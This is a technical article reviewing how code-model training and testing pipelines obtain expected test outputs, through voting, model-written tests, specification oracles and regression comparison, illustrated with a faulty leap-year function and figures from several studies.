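| Programs written by | Tests | Passing programs that were right | Right programs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
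| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | TACO | 61.0% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CodeContests | 51.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HardTests | 79.2% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4o | TACO | 87.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o | CodeContests | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o | HardTests | 93.2% | 96.5% |

TACO's tests rejected about a quarter of GPT-4o's correct programs, even though its builders also obtained outputs by running a reference solution. Some of those outputs may have been wrong, but a test can also reject a correct program because it accepts only one of several valid answers, and the audit doesn't separate these causes. The tests also missed errors, and on the hardest problems, fewer than one in five of the Qwen programs that passed them were correct.

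### Agreement among model-written solutions

A newly invented problem has no human solution to run. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, trained models on contest-style problems written entirely by other models, including the solutions. Their pipeline samples several solutions to each problem from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, runs them all on every test input and records the most common output as the expected one. It then picks the solution that does best on half of the tests, and discards the problem unless that solution also does best on the other half.

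As a further check, GPT-5 attempts each problem, and Wu and colleagues drop the problem if GPT-5's program fails every recorded test. This removed about 37% of the problems. They take such failures to mean that the problem is ambiguous or incomplete, but this step should also remove some problems for which the majority was wrong. GPT-5 passed all the tests on its first attempt for 67% of the remaining problems. For the rest, either its program or some of the recorded outputs must have been wrong, and the pipeline keeps the recorded outputs.

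To measure the error rate, Wu and colleagues applied the vote to 500 existing problems with trusted tests. With eight solutions from DeepSeek-R1, 94.7% of the recorded outputs were right. The figure was 94.4% with four solutions and 95.1% with 16, which suggests that most of the remaining errors were mistakes the solutions shared. Using a second model helped more. In a separate comparison, replacing two of four DeepSeek-R1 solutions with two from another model raised the share of correct outputs from 89.9% to 92.6%.

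The error rate was higher on the invented problems. Wu and colleagues checked 150 of them by hand and found that 87.3% had correct recorded outputs. Nearly all the errors were in problems that asked for a function instead of a complete program that prints its answer, where the recorded output was empty. Presumably the candidate solutions defined the function, printed nothing and so agreed with each other. A filter now removes such cases, which would leave about one faulty problem in the sample.

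*rStar-Coder* (2025) uses both human solutions and voting to get expected outputs. For 37,754 contest problems, its pipeline runs a human solution. GPT-4o wrote 1.57 million new problems based on these. For each new problem, the reasoning model QwQ-32B writes 16 solutions, which the pipeline runs on at least 50 inputs. It normally keeps a problem only if at least 60% of the solutions agree on the whole set of outputs. The pipeline kept only 24% of the new problems.

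This rule depends on wrong programs making different mistakes. The five faulty programs make up 62.5% of the leap-year group from the previous section, so the pipeline would accept their outputs. For problems based on difficult contest questions, the threshold falls to 40%, so matching outputs from seven of 16 programs are enough.

Even so, running code was far more accurate than asking a model for the answer. On 3,150 inputs from 64 contest problems, the majority output matched the human solution's output 96.8% of the time. When GPT-4o wrote inputs and outputs directly, only 12.7% of the outputs were right. Newer models would do better, but the size of the gap explains why dataset builders prefer to record outputs for difficult problems. Accuracy may be lower than 96.8% on invented problems, where the audit by Wu and colleagues found more errors than on existing ones.

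### Expected values written by a model

For easier tasks, some builders let a model write the whole test. In *KodCode*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write both a solution and its tests for each question. They kept the pair if the solution passed and the tests reached every branch of the code. Otherwise GPT-4o rewrote both from scratch, up to ten times, and they discarded the question if every attempt failed. They replaced the tests too because, if a test with a wrong expected value were kept, even a correct solution would fail on every later attempt.

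Overwriting the expected values with the program's output would have avoided most of these attempts by making the first pair agree. Rewriting both the solution and the test takes more attempts, but a pair can pass only if the model's expected values match what its program returns. However, each new attempt is also another chance for a pair to pass because its solution and test share the same mistake.

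Xu and colleagues tried their method on 90 simple exercises with human-written tests. GPT-4o's solutions passed its own tests for 80 exercises, and 78 of these also passed the human tests after a manual review of ambiguous cases. On 381 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, 190 solutions passed GPT-4o's tests and 189 of those were correct. Any test that a correct solution passes must have the correct expected value, so very few of the accepted tests can have been wrong. But GPT-4o may have seen some of these published problems in training, and the figures don't measure how well the method works on newly invented questions.

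In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite existing exercises as clearer questions and to write about 20 tests for each. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B then wrote one program per question. The team deleted every test that this program failed, along with any question left with fewer than five tests. Judging by the dataset's totals before and after, this removed about 39% of the tests.

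Zeng and colleagues argue that the remaining tests are more useful because they "point to the same implicit program". But if that program is wrong, the filter deletes the correct assertions that contradict it, whereas overwriting would have made them wrong.

Missing test cases may be a bigger weakness of model-written tests than wrong expected values. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) compared the verdicts of model-written tests with those of tests written by human experts. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Among tests that people had confirmed as correct, it was only 0.09. According to the paper, wrong programs passed mainly because test cases were missing.

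### Training the coder and the tester together

When a system trains a model to write tests, it can use a disagreement between program and test to calculate a reward. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* presents a system called CURE, in which one model learns both roles. Each training task comes with some trusted tests, and a program counts as right if it passes all of them. CURE then runs the model's own tests on the same programs and rewards each test as follows:

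```
every right program passes:  + number of wrong programs that fail
some right program fails:    − number of wrong programs that pass
```

Suppose the trusted tests for the leap-year task include 1900. A generated test that expects `false` for 1900 passes the three right programs and fails the five wrong ones, so it earns +5. A test that expects `true` earns −5, and one that always passes earns 0. CURE never overwrites the expected value, so the tester learns from the mistake. But if the trusted tests include no century year, all eight programs count as right and every generated test earns 0, whether it expects `true` or `false` for 1900.

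The paper also works out when many imperfect tests can rank programs reliably. Let *p* be the share of generated tests that are right, *u* the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and *v* the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test. If programs are ranked by the number of tests they pass, adding tests makes the ranking more reliable only when:

```
p(1 − u) − (1 − p)v > 0
```

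If wrong programs rarely match wrong tests, *v* is close to 0 and a fairly small share of right tests is enough. The paper warns that this may not hold for tasks with only two possible outputs. For tests about 1900, *u* is 0 and *v* is 1, so more than half of the tests must be right. Overwriting a test with a faulty program's output also raises *v*, because that program then matches the wrong value.

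Like *Code-A1*, a system called UTRL trains one model to write code and another to catch its bugs. *RM-RF* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1.

### Do errors in the tests make the trained model worse?

He and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own, and kept everything else the same. They then measured the share of 105 new problems that each model solved:

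| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

With one attempt per problem, the difference is fewer than three problems and could be due to chance. With ten attempts, it is about eight problems. In the audit, TACO's tests accepted more wrong programs and rejected more correct ones, so the experiment cannot show which kind of error caused the harm.

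Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of deleting the tests that their Qwen program failed. They trained reward models, which score a program without running it, on the data before and after this filtering, and used them to pick the best of 16 programs. Filtering raised the average benchmark score from 45.2 to 47.7 for programs by Llama 3.1 8B and from 56.6 to 57.6 for programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, although the latter's scores on HumanEval fell. Discarding the failed tests therefore seems better on average than keeping them unchanged, at least for training a reward model.

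Choosing better example solutions also helps. When Wu and colleagues trained a model to imitate 64,000 solutions, it scored 53.4% on LiveCodeBench if their pipeline had checked the solutions and 47.0% if it had not. This comparison used no test rewards, so it doesn't show how wrong expected values affect reinforcement learning. They reserve their most strongly verified data for reinforcement learning.

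Requiring solutions to pass every test can also remove useful training examples. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* reports a gain of 2 to 4 percentage points from accepting solutions that fail some tests, or from letting a language model help judge them. The gain depended on strong and varied tests.

None of these experiments compares overwriting with another way of handling a failing test. The AceCoder data could be used to do this. One version of the data would delete the tests that the Qwen program failed, as Zeng and colleagues did, and another would keep those tests but replace their expected values with the program's outputs. Training the same model on each version would show whether the extra tests are worth the extra errors.

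### When the program's output is the right answer

Recording a program's output as the expected value is valid when the question is what the code does, whether or not it should. Li, Su and Lyu (2026) built the RepoReason benchmark around this question in *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*. It takes tests from seven established Python projects and hides the expected value in an assertion. A model must work out the value by reading the project's code.

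Models may have memorized the original tests during training, so another model first rewrites each test with different inputs. Because the old expected values no longer apply, the pipeline replaces the assertions with print statements, runs the test and builds new assertions from the printed values. This resembles overwriting but hides no disagreement, because the old values were for different inputs. The pipeline also excludes results that can change between runs, such as timestamps, and assertions that several values would satisfy.

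Rewriting the tests lowered the share of questions DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus answered correctly from 73.2% to 61.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model in the comparison, answered 67.0% of the 2,492 rewritten questions correctly.

If one of the projects contained the faulty leap-year function, the correct answer for 1900 in this benchmark would be `true`. A model that answered `false`, based on the actual calendar rule, would be wrong about what the code returns.

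## How can a pipeline tell a wrong test from a wrong program?

When `assertFalse(isLeapYear(1900))` fails, the test expects `false` and the program returns `true`. Overwriting the assertion always accepts the program's answer. The usual reliability of the program and the model helps estimate which answer is more likely to be right, but settling a particular case takes further evidence, such as a written rule, the answers of other programs or the reason for a recent change. Without such evidence, the pipeline can still keep both answers and leave the decision to a person.

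### Repairing only what cannot change the meaning

A pipeline can fix a missing import without deciding whether the test or the program is wrong. *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents ORION, which makes only this kind of repair. ORION checks Python pull requests by running the same generated tests on the code before and after the change. Before running the tests, it makes a single pass of predefined edits that correct indentation and misspelled names, add missing imports, and replace imports of modules that don't exist. These edits use only the text of the test and the project, so they can't copy the program's output into an assertion.

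Fu and colleagues don't let ORION's repair step change a test's logic, because adapting a test to one version could hide a real difference between the two. The step would therefore leave `assertFalse(isLeapYear(1900))` alone, and the test would still fail on the faulty function. But it would also leave a wrong expected value in place. They measured how ORION performs without several of its other components, but didn't compare this restriction with repair that can change a test's logic.

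### Consulting a written requirement

The comment above `isLeapYear` states the century rule, so it supports the test. A pipeline can use this kind of evidence by showing a model the requirement without the code and comparing the model's answer with the program's output.

Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried this on ten real bugs from a Java library of text and number utilities. Working from the developers' fix for each bug, they described the corrected behaviour in plain language and deliberately left some ambiguity. They also wrote a reference oracle for each requirement. Five models then received the requirement and the method's name and types, but no code or examples, and wrote Java code to calculate the expected result. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the reference oracle on 88.9% of the test cases and with the program on 85.9%. Three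 of the other four also agreed with the reference oracle more often than with the program.

Even with an accuracy of 89%, most of a model's disagreements with the program can be false alarms. The reference oracle agreed with the program on 95.8% of the cases. If the oracle was always right, the program was wrong in only 4.2% of them, but DeepSeek-V3 disagreed with the program in 14.1%. Even if the model had caught every error, about 70% of its disagreements would have been false alarms.

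Accuracy also varied widely between bugs. All five models handled a time-zone lookup perfectly, but none did well on a bug that involved choosing a number type by counting digits. The requirements may also have been unusually helpful, because Ma and Eisty wrote them after seeing the fixes. A requirement written before anyone knew about a bug might not cover the case that the program gets wrong. If the comment on `isLeapYear` mentioned only the four-year rule, the faulty program would match it.

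Hamidi and colleagues tested specification oracles on their 6,066 hard-to-find faults in model-written Python programs. They selected generated tests whose inputs made a faulty program return a wrong output, then gave a model each test prefix and the task description. The model wrote a new assertion without seeing the faulty program. If the new test stopped with a runtime error, the model received the error message and had up to five attempts to fix it. If failed assertions counted as runtime errors, this step could have undone some correct assertions.

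The results cover 20 combinations of a benchmark and a model that wrote the faulty programs. For test suites chosen to reach a high mutation score, the new assertions raised average fault detection from about 2% to 8%. Detection rose from 1% to 28.6% in the best combination but stayed below 14% in 18 of the 20. The inputs partly explain these low rates. They triggered only 32.2% of the faults on average, so even perfect expected values could not have raised average detection above 32.2%.

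Suites chosen for statement or branch coverage showed no improvement. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to the unchanged test prefixes. But a better assertion on the same prefix should detect more faults, so this part of the result is hard to interpret.

### Comparing independent judgements

A single model may misread a requirement, so some systems collect several interpretations of it. *Hallucination to Consensus* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) describes CANDOR, which writes Java tests from the code and then corrects their expected values using a description of what the code should do.

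In one CANDOR example, a function adds up a list after squaring some entries and cubing others, depending on their positions. A bug stops it from cubing the fifth entry. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, CANDOR's first draft of the test copied the bug and gave 27 as the expected sum. One model then turned the description into a list of requirements, and three copies of a reasoning model, called panelists, separately checked the expected sum against them. Another model condensed the panelists' long answers, and a final one, the curator, compared their arguments and changed the sum to the correct value, 147. Overwriting the expected sum with the program's output would have changed it back to 27.

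Xu and colleagues measured the share of expected values that were right on short programs from HumanEval-Java and LeetCode:

| Who decides the expected value | HumanEval-Java | LeetCode, medium | LeetCode, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panelist | 82.4% | 85.5% | 82.7% |
| Majority of three panelists | 89.6% | 91.0% | 87.7% |
| Three panelists and a curator | 91.0% | 93.0% | 89.4% |

Most of the gain came from using three panelists instead of one. They clearly disagreed in more than 70% of cases, so each had many chances to correct the others' mistakes. Weighing their arguments instead of counting their votes added two percentage points on LeetCode's medium problems, and less than two on its hard problems and on HumanEval-Java.

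These figures are for correct programs. When Xu and colleagues planted faults in the medium LeetCode programs, accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.1%. The panelists worked from the description and the tests, so a fault in the code could mislead them only through the draft assertions.

For the leap-year function, the panelists would probably all apply the century rule from the comment, and the curator would keep `false`. But the three panelists are the same model reading the same text, so an ambiguous sentence could mislead them all into agreeing on a wrong value. Even at 91% accuracy, a suite of ten assertions would contain about one wrong value, and each wrong value could make a correct program fail. The methods in the experiment were also short and did not depend on other classes. Accuracy may be lower for ordinary business code, where descriptions are often incomplete.

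A pipeline can also compare a program with other versions of it. TrickCatcher, presented in *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), does this to look for bugs in programs that pass their existing tests. It gives a model the program and its specification, asks for repaired versions and drops any that fail the existing tests. A model also writes a script to generate new inputs. TrickCatcher then runs the original program and the remaining versions on each input and looks for differences in their outputs.

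In one example, a program should accept three numbers only if they are 5, 5 and 7 in some order, but it accepts any three numbers that add up to 17, such as 5, 4 and 8. Of the three versions that pass the existing tests, two still check only the sum and the third rejects 5, 4 and 8, so a majority vote would wrongly accept those numbers as correct.

TrickCatcher ignores every version that agrees with the original program and takes the most common answer among the rest as the expected value. Liu and colleagues chose this rule because a model that repairs a program often copies its bug. In the leap-year example, if five repaired versions returned `true` for 1900, like the original, and three returned `false`, TrickCatcher would choose `false`, whereas a reward based on majority agreement would favour `true`.

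With ten versions of each C++ program and no other changes, the rule raised precision, the share of reported failures that reveal a real bug, from 48% to 59%. It also raised recall, the share of real problems found, from 16% to 22%. The complete system, using GPT-3.5, reached 70% to 83% precision and 29% to 37% recall across three sets of programs. With the newer DeepSeek-V3, it reached 90% precision and 44% recall on the set of AI-written programs.

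However, every program in these tests contained a bug, which favours a method that treats the program as wrong whenever another version disagrees with it. On correct programs, TrickCatcher averaged 2.57 false alarms with two versions and 5.00 with ten, because each extra version can wrongly disagree with the program. For a rival method based on majority voting, false alarms from wrong expected values fell from 14.01 to 1.67 as versions were added. The rival method also produced about 26 false alarms from invalid inputs, which TrickCatcher avoided by generating its inputs with a script.

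A correct leap-year function could trigger such a false alarm. Suppose one altered version had the century rule but not the exception for years divisible by 400. It would return `false` for 2000, and if all the other versions correctly returned `true`, TrickCatcher would take `false` as the expected value.

### Looking for recorded values that do not fit

The methods so far start from a disagreement between the test and the program. In *From Implemented to Expected Behaviors*, Ruberto, Perera and colleagues propose LLMProphet to check assertions that already pass because they contain the program's own output.

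LLMProphet would run a leave-one-out check on the tests for a class, taking one test at a time and asking a model whether each assertion would hold in a correct program. The prompt would include the names and types of the class's methods but not their code. It would also include all the other tests as examples, with a warning that some may be wrong.

Ruberto and colleagues tested one example, in which a customer wants to fly on 20 May and can move the date by up to four days. The recorded assertion expects a flight on 15 May, which is five days early. All five models they tried recognised that the assertion was wrong. They then gave GPT-4o between zero and ten example tests and varied how many of those were faulty. GPT-4o rejected 15 May in all ten combinations. It also accepted 19 May, a correct date, in every combination except the one with five examples that were all faulty.

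GPT-4o got both dates right even without any examples, so the experiment doesn't show that comparing a test with its neighbours helps. The names `PreferenceDate` and `flexibilityDays` may have given the model enough information. Ruberto and colleagues acknowledge that the examples made little difference here and expect them to matter more for complex classes. They had not yet built a tool that carries out the whole procedure.

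In the leap-year suite, the other recorded values are `false` for 2023 and `true` for 2024 and 2000. The wrong value for 1900, `true`, is consistent with them, because all four match the rule that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year. A model could reject it from knowledge of the calendar, but not by comparing it with the other values. With a company's private discount rule, the model might have neither knowledge of the rule nor an inconsistency among the values to help it.

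### Comparing a change with its stated purpose

When a developer has just changed the program, a pipeline can compare the new version's output with the old version's and use the description of the change to help explain any difference. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) presents Testora, a tool that does this.

Given a pull request, Testora prompts a model for up to 40 short examples that use the changed code and runs them on the old and new versions. If the outputs differ, it repeats the run to rule out chance. A model then answers five questions: whether the difference is noteworthy, whether it could be random, whether the example uses only public functions, whether its inputs are valid, and whether the difference matches the developer's intent. Testora reports a problem only if all five answers indicate an unintended change.

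One pull request to SciPy was meant to let an entropy function accept more types of array. It also changed the function's result for the same 14 numbers from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The pull request's description gave no reason for the result to change, so Testora reported the difference. SciPy's developers confirmed the bug and fixed it.

Testora found 19 such regressions in hundreds of pull requests to four Python projects. Pradel reported the 13 that were still present, and developers confirmed ten. In a sample of 164 differences that Pradel labelled by hand, only 25 were unintended, so reporting every difference would have been wrong 85% of the time. The five questions raised precision to 58%, with a recall of 60%. At those rates, Testora would find about 15 of the 25 unintended changes and raise around 11 false alarms. Checking a pull request took 12.3 minutes on average and cost $0.003 in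 model fees.

ORION makes the same comparison but first has a model list, for each changed function, what should stay the same and what should change. It writes tests for the items on these lists and uses the lists again to judge any differences. Fu and colleagues evaluated it on 154 pull requests, half of which had introduced a regression. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they report:

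| Method | Regressions found, out of 77 | Clean changes flagged, out of 77 |
|---|---|---|
| ORION with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49 | 34 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 13 |
| Testora with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, asked directly | 14 | 5 |

ORION found the most regressions but also flagged 44% of the clean changes. For 11 of its 49 correct warnings, the tests did not clearly relate to the regression developers had reported, so some of those warnings may have been right by luck. The lists of expected behaviour seem to matter a lot. When Fu and colleagues generated tests directly from the code changes, without the lists or the analysis behind them, the number of regressions found fell from 49 to 20.

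They also ran ORION on 1,459 recently merged pull requests, and it gave only 28 warnings. Later changes had already removed the behaviour behind nine of these. Of the other 19, nine looked like real bugs, and maintainers had confirmed eight. This 2% warning rate is hard to reconcile with the benchmark, where ORION flagged 44% of clean changes, so it is unclear how many false alarms a new user should expect. Fu and colleagues recommend having developers review ORION's warnings rather than letting the tool block changes.

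Becker and colleagues generated just-in-time catching tests at Meta. Harman and colleagues define a just-in-time test as one that is ready by the time a change first goes to reviewers but did not exist in time for the previous version. Tests designed around the change produced four times as many possible catches as ordinary hardening tests.

Becker and colleagues analysed 22,126 generated tests. Fixed rules and language models assessed the failures first, which reduced human review by 70%. Engineers looked at 41 reports and confirmed eight bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures, so they prevented about one serious failure for every ten reports. That may be worthwhile for systems as large as Meta's, but people still have to make the final decision.

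Comparing versions of the leap-year function exposes the bug only if it is new. Suppose a developer rewrites a correct `isLeapYear` to make it faster and drops the century rule. The result for 1900 changes from `false` to `true`, which has nothing to do with speed, so Testora or ORION could report it. A just-in-time catching test that expects `false` would also fail. But if the function never had the century rule, both versions return `true` for 1900, and comparing them doesn't reveal the bug.

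The same evidence can reveal a wrong test. If `assertTrue(isLeapYear(1900))` fails after a pull request described as adding the century rule, the failure is expected, and the developer can correct the test instead of doubting the fix.

### Keeping a record of the disagreement

All of these methods leave some cases undecided or decide them wrongly. A pipeline that still wants a passing test could overwrite the value but keep a record of what it did:

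```java
// Recorded from program output; not reviewed
// Model's original expected value: false
assertTrue(isLeapYear(1900));
```

A developer who later adds the century rule would see from the label that nobody had checked `true` and that the model first predicted `false`. The label would also help reviewers choose which of hundreds of recorded values to check, because it would mark those where the program's output replaced a different prediction.

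The label needs to be readable by software as well as people. JUnit, the standard testing framework for Java, lets programmers tag tests and leave out those with a given tag. A pipeline could tag every test that contains an unreviewed recorded value, still run these tests to detect later changes, and leave them out when it grades candidate programs or counts the bugs a test generator has found. Because a tag applies to a whole test, the pipeline would have to keep recorded assertions and assertions based on a specification in separate tests.

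Leaving the test for 1900 out of the reward gives the model no signal about the century rule, but it also avoids training the model towards the bug. Once a reviewer restores `false` as the expected result, the test can count towards the reward again.

The complete procedure is a proposal rather than established practice, although several tools do parts of it. Randoop keeps recorded tests and error-revealing tests in separate files, and ReAssert shows the old and new assertions side by side before a programmer accepts a repair. Every test in ORION has an `oracle_ref` field that identifies the item of expected behaviour the test checks. This field resembles a label for where an expected value came from, but ORION uses it to find items that no test covers yet, not to mark recorded outputs. Other tools may keep fuller records than their published descriptions mention.

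Reviewing every disagreement immediately would be impractical if a third of new tests fail, as in the earlier calculation with a reliable program. If the pipeline stores the original value, the review can wait until someone changes the function or wants to use the test as a reward. The pipeline could also recheck stored disagreements when a better model or a clearer requirement becomes available.
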